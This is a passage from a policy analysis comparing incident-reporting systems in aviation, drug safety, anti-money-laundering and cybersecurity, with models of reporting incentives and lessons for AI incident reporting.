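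The main reason short-haul pilots gave for not reporting was complicated, time-consuming software, followed by negative reactions from their superiors. Long-haul pilots put their superiors' reactions first. Almost half of all the pilots surveyed were writing fewer reports than ten years earlier, and 3% were writing more. The survey predates the current European law, so it cannot show whether the law's new protections have helped.

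The FAA encourages reports of collisions with birds and other wildlife but mostly does not require them. Even so, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach its reporting systems. At least ten systems contribute, so an airport or control tower may report a collision that the pilot doesn't. Bird strikes are also seldom anyone's fault, which makes them easy to admit to, so the estimate is probably a poor guide to how often pilots report their own mistakes.

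### How a drug report reaches VigiBase

Governments began to collect reports of side effects systematically after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. WHO started an international programme in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the programme's database, VigiBase, which now holds tens of millions of reports.

If a patient in Britain develops liver failure after starting a new drug, the patient or the doctor may report it to the British regulator through the voluntary Yellow Card scheme. The regulator removes the patient's name and sends the report to VigiBase, where analysts use statistics to look for drugs and symptoms that appear together more often than expected by chance. A few cases from each of several countries can reveal a danger that would not have been apparent from any one country's reports.

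If the doctor tells the manufacturer instead, the company must report a serious reaction to the British regulator. If it sells the drug in the United States, it must also report serious reactions missing from the drug's label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, wherever the patient lives. EU law has a similar 15-day rule for serious reactions, including those outside the EU.

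The company route doesn't depend on the British government's willingness to share, and foreign law sets a deadline for the company's report. No treaty sets a deadline for sending reports to VigiBase. But the company can report only what someone has told it, and it has no legal reason to inform a country where it doesn't sell the drug, while a report in VigiBase can still reach that country.

### How many side effects go unreported

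*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared official reports of side effects with an independent count, for example from hospital records. The median share that went unreported was 94%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

The practical loss is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the missing reports concerned mild, well-known reactions, which some regulators do not ask doctors to report for established drugs. Regulators also collect these reports mainly to discover new dangers, and a few good reports may be enough for that. Missing 85% of serious reactions is a bigger problem, because it can delay the discovery of a rare reaction by years.

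Legally requiring doctors to report does not seem to solve the problem. Doctors in Sweden must report serious reactions, but Bäckström, Mjörndal and Dahlqvist (2004), in *Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions in Sweden*, searched patient records at hospitals in the north of the country and found that 86% of the reactions doctors should have reported were missing from the official system. The international review found a similar rate for serious reactions. The studies covered different reactions and used different methods, so they do not prove that the legal duty had no effect, but a large effect seems unlikely.

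Drug companies do better on punctuality. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million reports from 2004 to mid-2014 that companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days. About 90% arrived on time. Of the roughly 160,000 late reports, some 40,000 concerned patients who had died, and reports of deaths were more likely than others to be late. They suggested that companies might be delaying bad news, although a death can also take longer to investigate. Their data contained only reports that eventually arrived, so the 90% figure does not account for events that companies never reported.

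### Missing details and duplicate reports

VigiBase's staff use a score called vigiGrade to measure how complete reports are. Each report starts at 1 and loses a fraction of its score for each important gap. Leaving out the time between taking the drug and falling ill halves the score, and leaving out the patient's age cuts it by 30%, so a report with both gaps scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2014) scored about five years of reports and found that only 13% exceeded 0.8, their standard for a well-documented case.

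The score measures whether fields are filled in, not whether the information is correct. A short report also scores no higher for being the first sign of a new danger. Still, an analyst can do little with a case without knowing whether the illness began before or after the patient took the drug.

Duplicate reports cause the opposite error. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same liver failure, and the manufacturer may report it in several countries. If all these reports reach VigiBase, one case can look like a cluster. Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007) built a program that compares dates, ages, drugs and symptoms to find likely duplicates. In a test on the WHO data, it found 63% of the known duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Matching would be much easier with patients' names, but regulators have removed them for good reasons, and any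 international system for confidential reports faces the same difficulty.

### Is it the legal duty that produces reports?

The drug figures suggest that a duty to report works better on companies than on busy individuals. A drug company employs staff to file reports, and it risks losing its licence to sell the drug if it doesn't. Inspectors can also compare its internal complaint records with the reports it submitted. Nobody routinely checks whether a doctor has connected a patient's rash with a prescription. But companies learn of a side effect only after someone decides to tell them, so their good reporting record is measured against a much smaller set of events.

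Convenience and habit appear to strongly influence whether individuals report. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals fail to report side effects. In 95% of the studies, some professionals believed that only severe reactions were worth reporting, and in 77% some put off reporting or lacked the time or interest. Fear of punishment was not the main obstacle, whereas in aviation ASRS was designed partly to overcome it. Immunity would therefore probably do less to increase reporting by doctors than it has done for pilots.

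Most of this evidence is observational, so it cannot show how many extra reports a given rule produces. Countries that introduce a duty to report tend to improve forms, training and legal protection at the same time, and places with a strong safety culture may be more willing to pass strict laws. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) avoided these problems with a randomised trial in northern Portugal, in which they assigned groups of doctors either to receive education about side effects or to carry on as before. All the doctors were under the same law. Those in the educated groups reported about ten times as often as the others, although from a low starting point, and the effect was greatest in the first four months.

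No comparable trial has tested legal immunity. The closest thing to a test is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, an American railway programme modelled on ASRS. NASA runs both systems, and both promise confidentiality. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. One important difference is that railway workers can take part only if their employer does, while a pilot can write to NASA without asking anyone. The FAA had also consulted the aviation industry and unions early in designing ASRS. Confidentiality and an independent operator may be necessary for a system like this, but the railway case suggests they are not enough.

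Showing that reports prevent accidents is even harder. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions during critical parts of a flight, but accepts that nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. Flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, such as better engines and navigation.

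### Is aviation too standardised to be a model for AI?

Several commentators want AI incident reporting to copy the FAA's voluntary programmes, and Singapore has also drawn on the aviation comparison. One objection is that aviation is unusually standardised. Thousands of aircraft share the same certified parts, licensed crews follow written procedures, and ICAO's standard categories let analysts group similar events from different countries. AI systems have far more varied users and uses, and developers change them often.

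AI agents make the objection stronger. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent assembles its tools, data sources and helper programs as it works, so the combination that caused an incident may never have existed during testing and may never occur again. They argue that a useful report would have to describe the whole sequence of steps, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. They also list as an open question how to tell whether an incident is likely to happen elsewhere.

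The objection is right about statistics. A count of "agent deleted files" incidents would lump together events with little in common, and a rate per 1,000 uses would mean much less than EASA's rate per 1,000 airport movements. The objection is less convincing as a reason not to collect the reports. The TWA crash followed a misunderstanding that involved no standard part. Two crews had interpreted an ambiguous clearance in the same way, and a plain description of what happened to the first would have helped the second. Many ASRS reports are similar accounts of confusion, fatigue and poor communication. AI models are also standardised in one respect, since millions of people may use identical copies of the same model, and a weakness that one customer discovers may be present for all of them.

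Medicines are in some ways a closer comparison to AI than aviation is. Like an AI developer, a drug company sells an identical product to millions of people whose bodies and circumstances differ. As with the hospital network described earlier, the people who see the harm may not know its cause, and it may be impossible to tell whether the product was responsible in any one case. Drug regulators have always had to work with scattered, uncertain reports. If AI resembles medicines more than aviation, governments should expect voluntary reports from users to capture a small share of incidents, and many of those reports to lack important details.

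AI companies also differ from airlines in ways that have little to do with standardisation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to disclose technical information, and that their employees have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme. A close partnership between a regulator and a few powerful developers could also make the regulator too sympathetic to them. These differences matter most for voluntary reports from companies. An engineer who can report directly to an independent body, as a pilot can, needs much less cooperation from the employer, but would still need legal protection from being fired or sued for reporting.

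## What happens when reports of suspected financial crime must cross a border?

Unlike a report about an engine fault or a drug's side effect, a report of suspected money laundering is useful only if it names the person or company suspected. Almost every country requires banks to file such reports, which are called suspicious activity reports (SARs) in American law and suspicious transaction reports in European law.

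A bank files its report with the financial intelligence unit (FIU) of the country where the bank is established. The FIU compares the report with other records and passes promising cases to police or prosecutors. The bank needs only a suspicion to file a report, and in most countries a customer cannot sue it over one made in good faith.

Financial intelligence units (FIUs) mostly decide for themselves what to share abroad. They founded the Egmont Group in Brussels in 1995, and it now connects 182 of them through a protected network, the Egmont Secure Web. An FIU can ask a foreign counterpart for information or send information without being asked, which members call a spontaneous disclosure. The group's principles encourage both practices but are not law.

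### One payment in three countries

Suppose a man in Portugal opens an account with an online payment firm based in Luxembourg. Strangers send him €40,000, and the same afternoon he transfers it to a company's bank account in Canada.

The firm's software may not flag the transfers, or an employee may believe his story about selling a boat. If the firm does become suspicious, it must report him to Luxembourg's FIU, even if he has never been to Luxembourg.

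EU law then requires Luxembourg to forward the report to Portugal, where he lives. The Portuguese FIU may have thousands of other reports to read and may not recognize his name. It needs Luxembourg's consent to give the information to the Portuguese police.

EU law does not require either country to tell Canada. They may volunteer the information, but they have no particular reason to think the Canadian company matters. The company's bank may have reported it to the Canadian FIU, which could then ask Luxembourg about the sender, but the FIU would first have to pick out this transfer from all the others the company received. The Egmont Group recommends answering requests within a month, and by then the company may have emptied its account.

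Every firm and FIU in this example could obey the law, and the report might still never reach the country where the money is.

### How many reports cross a border?

American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year FinCEN, the American FIU, made 359 spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs, or about one for every 13,000 SARs. It also answered 1,115 of the 1,131 foreign requests it received. The ratio of disclosures to SARs understates how much is shared, because many SARs have no foreign connection and one disclosure can draw on several of them. Still, foreign FIUs evidently learn what is in American reports mainly by asking, which they have no reason to do if they don't know their country has a problem.

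How many reports a European country receives depends heavily on its rules. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* counts almost 3.5 million reports. France, which has nearly four times as many people, received just over 211,000 that year, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Tracfin's 2024 Activity Report* (2025). Dutch firms must report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU decides which are suspicious, whereas French firms make that judgement before they report.

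*From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 report by the EU police agency Europol, gives the best-known estimate of how many reports lead to action. Authorities investigated only about 10% of the almost 1 million reports that the EU's FIUs received in 2014. That share had hardly changed since 2006, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*. Britain and the Netherlands received more than 65% of the reports, so the 10% figure largely reflects what those two countries count as a report.

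Newer American figures show that a report can be useful even if nobody investigates it. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency found at least one bank report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, although only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. (These figures include routine reports of large cash payments.) Across five FBI programmes, about 20,000 of the year's SARs, roughly 0.4% of the total, named someone under investigation. Most reports are therefore irrelevant to a given agency at a given time, but an investigator who already has a suspect's name often finds a report on that person.

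This use of the reports depends on being able to search them. FinCEN gives 464 American agencies direct access to its database, while a foreign FIU has to send a request and wait for a reply. Five of 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards had used the Egmont channel.

OCCRP's *Europol Urges EU Financial Agencies to Enhance Money Laundering Investigations* reports that Europol's director said in 2017 that the authorities' response was "simply too slow" for money that moves almost instantly. FIUs can act faster in some cases. Through FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, American investigators ask foreign FIUs to help stop stolen money before it disappears. The programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of that. These cases are easier than most because a victim has complained and the bank knows where it sent the money.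 In most laundering cases, an FIU must first work out that a crime took place, because nobody has complained.

### Can high fines make reports less useful?

The earlier warning about excessive fines comes from Takáts's "crying wolf" model, which has one bank and one government. The bank pays to check a payment and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the payment, and the government decides how hard to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank. If the bank files a needless report, it loses only the effort of writing it.

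The bank will therefore report even a payment that looks innocent when

q × d × F > c,

where q is the probability that such a payment is laundering, d is the probability that the government discovers laundering that nobody reported, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 payments are laundering and that the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. The checks flag 9 of the 10 laundering payments and 99 of the 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only these 108 payments, one report in 12 is genuine. One laundering payment remains among the 892 that look innocent, so q is 1/892. If a report costs $50 and d is 1%, the bank will begin to report innocent-looking payments once the fine exceeds

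50 × 892 × 100 = $4.46 million.

The bank then reports all 1,000 payments, and one report in 100 is genuine. The government has no better idea of where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

A fine can also be too low. If each check costs the bank $1, a fine below about $71,000 makes it cheaper not to check at all. As fines rise from zero, the number of successful prosecutions first increases and then falls.

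In the model, the government investigates more when laundering becomes more harmful, so d rises and the bank starts to over-report at a lower fine. Takáts therefore concluded that fines should fall as the harm grows, but the United States raised both fines and investigative effort after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Takáts also suggested a fee for each report and a period without fines for banks that report well.

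These results depend on the assumptions that the bank is honest but never certain, that it faces no penalty for a false alarm, and that nobody can later check what it knew when it decided. They also depend on the assumption that a report conveys little beyond the fact that the bank filed it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful today. A SAR contains names, account details and a written explanation, and software can search millions of them, so worthless reports about other people don't stop an investigator who already has a name from finding a useful report about that person. Worthless reports are a greater problem for an FIU that has to find suspects nobody has identified yet, and those are the suspects a foreign government would most want to be warned about.

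### What the evidence says about over-reporting

American figures from the model's period fit its predictions. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that financial institutions were increasingly filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutors also had new priorities after 2001, and the national totals don't show how much of the decline in prosecutions came from that change and how much from worse reports.

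Evidence from Italy is mixed. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) concluded that Italian bankers probably do over-report. But Gara and colleagues, as described earlier, found that the extra reports banks filed after inspections were not all poor. The increase was clearest when the authorities followed an inspection with further action. The two findings may be compatible, because an inspector can examine how a bank makes its decisions, while the fines in the model apply only to what the bank missed.

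*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compares 28 EU countries, using reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Reports per person more than tripled on average between 2006 and 2014. Countries with more reports also had more convictions, though each additional report added less. This relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for each country's fixed characteristics and for the general rise in both figures over time. The result gives governments little reason to treat a rising number of reports as a success. The reports may still have been useful, because convictions for laundering leave out seized money and cases of fraud or drug dealing that the reports helped to solve.

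### Europe's duty to forward reports

The EU's duty to "promptly forward" any report that concerns another member state has applied since June 2017. Forwarding should be automatic, without officials first judging whether the suspicion is sound.

Few FIUs complied at first with the duty to forward reports. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2019)371* (2019) found that 16 member states had each forwarded fewer than 100 reports across borders in 2018, and that six did not use the forwarding function of FIU.net, the EU's exchange network, at all. Only one country had substantially increased its forwarding since the duty began.

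Financial intelligence units (FIUs) disagreed about when a report was relevant to another country. FIU.net also broke down repeatedly, and four FIUs came to treat the Egmont network as an equal alternative even inside the EU. Requests for information worked better than forwarding reports, but while five countries answered in a week or less on average, five others took about a month. EU police forces must answer some requests within three days.

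FIU.net has a matching tool that could help in cases like the payment to Canada, at least between EU members. It lets FIUs compare anonymised lists of names and learn only whether there is a match, so an FIU can find out which counterpart to ask without revealing all its suspects. Eighteen FIUs were using it in December 2017.

Forwarding has since become routine in some places. Luxembourg is the legal home of many online payment firms that serve the whole EU, and these firms made about 70% of the country's money laundering reports in 2024. Luxembourg's FIU passes their reports to the other EU countries concerned, increasingly automatically, according to CRF's *Rapport annuel 2024*. Small recipients can face a heavy load. Estonia's FIU received 14,185 notifications in 2024 and nearly 20,000 transfers of information from abroad, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian FIU annual report*. If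 countries forward everything to avoid criticism, over-reporting could move from banks to FIUs.

The EU has set up an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, partly to fix these problems. AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026) describes how FIUs attach files in different formats and levels of detail, which leads to incomplete reports and follow-up questions. It proposes common templates for every kind of exchange. In July 2026 AMLA (2026) also began consulting on criteria for deciding when a report concerns another country. FIU.net could apply these criteria automatically and send either the full report or a short set of key data.

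AMLA scheduled the final draft of the criteria for the last quarter of 2026. Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026) gives July 2027 as the start date for some of the rules on templates and July 2028 for the more technical ones. According to PwC Legal, AMLA is due to take over FIU.net by 2027 and to begin supervising selected financial firms directly in 2028. FIUs will therefore have been required to forward reports for about a decade without agreed criteria for which ones to forward.

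### Legal limits on sharing

When a bank reports a customer, it is not allowed to tell them. This ban on "tipping off" keeps suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, but it also gives innocent customers no chance to correct a mistake. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported even Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate and Senate majority leader.

Secrecy also limits what a bank can tell the rest of its group abroad. American rules generally let a bank share a SAR with a parent company in another country, but not with its own foreign branches. In 2020 Congress ordered a trial of wider sharing within banking groups, excluding branches in China and Russia. A new EU regulation requires parent companies to have policies for sharing reports, and the analysis behind them, across the group, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026).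 This could let a bank act on a suspicion in several countries before any FIU had shared it with another.

An FIU must get the sender's consent before passing information on. This protects sources and investigations, but European FIUs have had to ask for consent case by case, which causes delays. Under the new templates, the sending FIU will consent by default to sharing with any competent authority in the receiving country, and will have to give a reason if it wants tighter limits.

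Data protection law should restrict transfers to countries outside the EU, but FIUs have applied it unevenly. Only four of the 24 member states that answered the European Commission reported national laws requiring those countries to guarantee adequate data protection. Most of the others relied on the Egmont Group's principles or on bilateral agreements, which cover confidentiality and permitted uses but give the person in the report no right to enforce them. Stricter application of the law would protect people better but probably reduce sharing.

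Governments also have reason to worry that a recipient will misuse the names in a report. In 2017 the Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's FIU over concerns about its handling of confidential information and its independence from the country's financial crime police, and lifted the suspension the following year. In 2020 Serbia's FIU asked banks for the account records of dozens of journalists and civil society groups, and UN human rights experts objected. An FIU that can choose what to share can withhold a report from a government that might misuse it. A worldwide duty to forward reports would need exceptions for such cases, but a government could also use those exceptions to withhold reports that would embarrass its own banks.

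### Finding the right country

Large companies can comply with a duty to file many reports. Ten institutions filed about 45% of all American suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). But a law that requires companies to report to one financial intelligence unit (FIU) only ensures that this FIU gets the information. The suspect, the victim, the money and the company may be in four different countries, and someone still has to decide which of those countries should receive the information.

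Europe's experience suggests that a general duty to forward reports is not enough. FIUs also need shared criteria, compatible data, a working network, and enough staff at the receiving FIU to read the reports. Feedback would help too, since the sender could learn which reports were useful. The European Commission found that when one FIU forwarded a bank's report to another, the bank apparently never heard what happened to it.

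Reports from banks are fairly easy to route to the right country, because the law requires banks to check who their customers are and where they live. Many online services, including AI services, know much less about their users.

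## What have voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting of cyberattacks each delivered?

A warning about a cyberattack can often be useful without a suspect's name. A hospital under attack can help others by sharing what security specialists call indicators, such as the internet address the attack came from or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Software can read and act on indicators, so they can cross a border without any official handling them. In a formal incident report, by contrast, the victim tells an authority what happened and how much damage the attack did. The United States has relied mainly on companies to share voluntarily, while the European Union requires incident reports by law.

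### Sector groups and Automated Indicator Sharing

A presidential directive of 1998 encouraged American industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes their purpose as gathering and sharing information about both successful and failed attacks. Each centre serves one sector, such as banking or electricity. Some have foreign members, so a bank in New York can warn one in Singapore without involving either government. The drawback is that Singapore's government may not hear about the attack.

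The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added a voluntary way to share information about cyberattacks through the US government. Under the Act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is open to foreign governments and companies. A participant's software sends CISA a threat indicator in a standard format. CISA's software checks it for personal information, and a person reviews doubtful cases. CISA then forwards the indicator to the other participants in real time, without naming the source.

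The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has followed the service since its early years. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025) gives these figures. The "indicators" include some advice on defences.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
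| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended on a few large contributors. The volume collapsed in 2022 after a federal participant that had shared about 9 million indicators left. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The yearly total adds the two collections together, so it probably counts most of the platform's indicators twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

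The decline happened partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the participants who supply data. The inspector general identified this problem in 2024, according to The Record.

The indicators were also hard to use. The inspector general found that most lacked the context decision makers needed to act (Defense One, 2022). CISA has since added a score showing its opinion of each indicator. Its officials told the inspectors that recipients could handle the volume but struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own sector.

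It is unclear how much protection the service provides for its cost of about $1 million a month. Private participants who spoke to the inspectors found it useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached gave feedback. The published counts don't separate foreign participants from American companies, so readers can't work out from them how much of the information leaves the country.

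### Why companies hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that can learn from each other's security work. In the simplest version of their model, firm A's total cost is

P(x + θy) × L + x,

where x is what A spends on security, y is what B spends, θ is the proportion of B's knowledge that B shares, and L is A's loss from a breach. P is the probability of a breach, which falls as the amount in brackets rises. If an outside body could force both firms to share, both would have lower costs. If each firm can choose, neither shares.

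An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each firm wants $90,000 worth of protection a year, and a firm that shares gives its partner the benefit of half its spending. Revealing attacks it has suffered also costs a firm $10,000 in legal advice and embarrassment, which the original model leaves out.

If neither A nor B shares, each spends $90,000. If both share, each spends $60,000 on security, gains $30,000 worth of protection from its partner, and pays $10,000 for revealing its attacks. If only A shares, A pays $100,000 while B needs to spend only $45,000.

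| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A pays $70,000, B pays $70,000 | A pays $100,000, B pays $45,000 |
| **A stays silent** | A pays $45,000, B pays $100,000 | A pays $90,000, B pays $90,000 |

Each firm pays less by staying silent, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent and pay $90,000 each, although each would pay only $70,000 if both shared. The table leaves out losses from breaches because each firm is equally well protected in all four cases.

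Removing the $10,000 cost would not solve the problem. If B shares, A would still pay less by staying silent ($45,000) than by sharing ($60,000). This is the free-rider problem, because when A stops sharing, B has to spend more on its own security, and A gets half the benefit of that extra spending too.

Other assumptions lead to different results. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which sharing leaves a firm slightly less secure, because it cuts its own spending by more than its partner's help makes up for, although its total costs still fall. They also leave out competition, which could make sharing less attractive if a company gains customers when its rival suffers a breach. However, *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reviews an earlier model that predicts firms will share willingly if their data are complementary.

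### Repeated dealing, membership rules and legal protection

Firms that deal with each other for years have more reason to share. In the example, A saves $25,000 in the year it stops sharing. If B then stops for good, A pays $20,000 more in every later year than if both had kept sharing. Sharing is therefore worthwhile for A as long as the chance of the arrangement lasting another year is at least 25 / (25 + 20), or about 56%.

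This works only if B notices that A has stopped sharing. A's silence might mean that it is hiding attacks it has suffered, or that it hasn't had any. Members of a small sector group may know each other well enough to guess. In AIS, which has had up to 304 participants and doesn't name its sources, a company can hardly tell who is holding back.

A group can also require members to contribute and expel those who don't, though AIS has no such rule. A strict rule excludes small organisations, which may have little to report but still need warnings. Some federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the expertise to produce indicators useful to others, so a participant that shares nothing isn't necessarily free riding.

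Gordon and colleagues propose a more elaborate rule. The group would charge each firm for its partner's losses from breaches and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the partner's expected losses if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm would then have a reason to prevent its partner's breaches as well as its own. But the group would need to know every member's losses and chances of a breach, which companies prefer to keep private.

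The 2015 Act instead lowers the cost of revealing an attack. It protects companies from certain lawsuits over information they share under its rules, exempts this sharing from antitrust law, and keeps the information out of public records requests. If these protections removed the whole $10,000 cost in the example, sharing would be worthwhile once the arrangement had at least a 33% chance of lasting another year, rather than 56%. Legal protection therefore helps repeated dealing work, but a firm can still gain in the short term by staying silent. Participation in AIS fell by two-thirds while the protections were fully in force, which is consistent with this.

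Those protections are now uncertain. The Act was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest short extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

Congress has been considering a longer renewal in its annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. CISA officials expected AIS to carry fewer indicators if the Act expired,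 but the inspector general's figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether that happened during the lapses.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing, to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Organisations may report less serious incidents and near misses voluntarily.

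The reporting clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident, and the report arrives in stages:

- Within 24 hours, the organisation sends an early warning, which must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
- Within 72 hours, it sends a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any indicators it has found.
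- Within a month of that assessment, it sends a final report on the probable cause, the remedies and any effects across borders.

NIS2 requires little information at first, so a company can give a warning before its engineers understand the attack. Unlike the health rules, it also gives companies no separate period to assess an attack before the 24 hours begin.

If an incident concerns two or more EU countries, NIS2 also requires the authority that receives the report to inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, "without undue delay". The authority must protect the reporting organisation's commercial interests and confidential information while doing so. The directive sets no deadline in hours for this step and does not require authorities to inform countries outside the EU.

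If an attack on a cloud company based in Ireland disrupts hospitals in France, the company reports to the Irish authorities, because NIS2 assigns cloud providers to the country of their main EU establishment. Ireland must then inform France. If the disruption is severe enough, the French hospitals must also report to their own authorities, so France could learn of the attack from Ireland or from the hospitals. Probably only the cloud company can explain what caused the harm that the hospitals describe.

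It is harder to say how well this works, because the anonymised summaries that national authorities send ENISA every three months cover only the incidents that organisations reported. Figures from an older EU reporting duty for telecom companies suggest that a threshold can also exclude many incidents. In the years around 2020, national authorities reported roughly 150 to 170 significant telecom incidents a year to ENISA, or about six per country, and most were system failures rather than attacks.

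Many governments also missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it of full compliance.

### The American duty that has not begun

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the change from voluntary to compulsory reporting came from concerns that followed major attacks, including the compromise of SolarWinds software, which let intruders into government networks, and the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline.

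Once CISA's final rule takes effect, CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious attack to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still there on 10 November. Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover fewer organisations and fit better with other federal reporting rules.

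For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form with standard terms for describing the attackers' methods. More than four years after Congress chose compulsory reporting, the United States has no results from it to compare with those of its voluntary system.

CIRCIA requires cyberattacks to be reported only to CISA, which will decide what to pass on to foreign governments.

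### What audits and fines have to do

Companies may be reluctant to report breaches because doing so can harm them. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their stock market value within two days of announcing a breach. Laube and Böhme also model whether a government can overcome this reluctance by auditing companies and penalising those with unreported breaches.

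Put simply, a company that knows about a breach will report it if

a × S > D,

where a is the probability that an audit will uncover an unreported breach, S is the penalty, and D is the cost of disclosure.

For a European company with a stock market value and annual sales of €1 billion each, D would be €21 million if a public report cut its value by 2.1%. For the most important organisations, NIS2 requires national law to allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. For this company, 2% of sales is €20 million, which would not outweigh the cost of disclosure even if audits found every unreported breach. If the authority kept the report confidential and D fell to €1 million, the same fine would be enough once audits found more than 5% of unreported breaches. Confidentiality can therefore improve compliance as much as a very large increase in fines.

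California's law on breaches of personal data led to a large number of reports. Laube and Böhme attribute this to the low cost of disclosure, as companies had little reason to fear compensation claims.

The harder problem is that an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Suppose the company above suffers ten breaches, detects seven and reports all seven. If each of the other three has a 5% chance of being discovered and fined €20 million, the company can expect to pay 3 × 5% × €20 million = €3 million, although it concealed nothing. A higher fine deters concealment more but also costs honest companies more.

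Companies can reduce this risk by looking harder for breaches, which is partly what the law intends. But in a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that a reporting duty can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the balance depends on how the authorities enforce the duty.

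The paper concludes that a duty to report can benefit society, but that the right level of penalties may be difficult to find even if authorities make good use of the reports. An authority has to turn one company's report into advice that prevents losses elsewhere. If it only files the report away, the company bears the burden of disclosure without any benefit.

Takáts predicted that fines would make banks over-report. Fines are less likely to have this effect with breaches, because a company that reports a breach is admitting its own failure, whereas a bank is accusing a customer. Companies may still over-report if they can file vague reports that admit very little.

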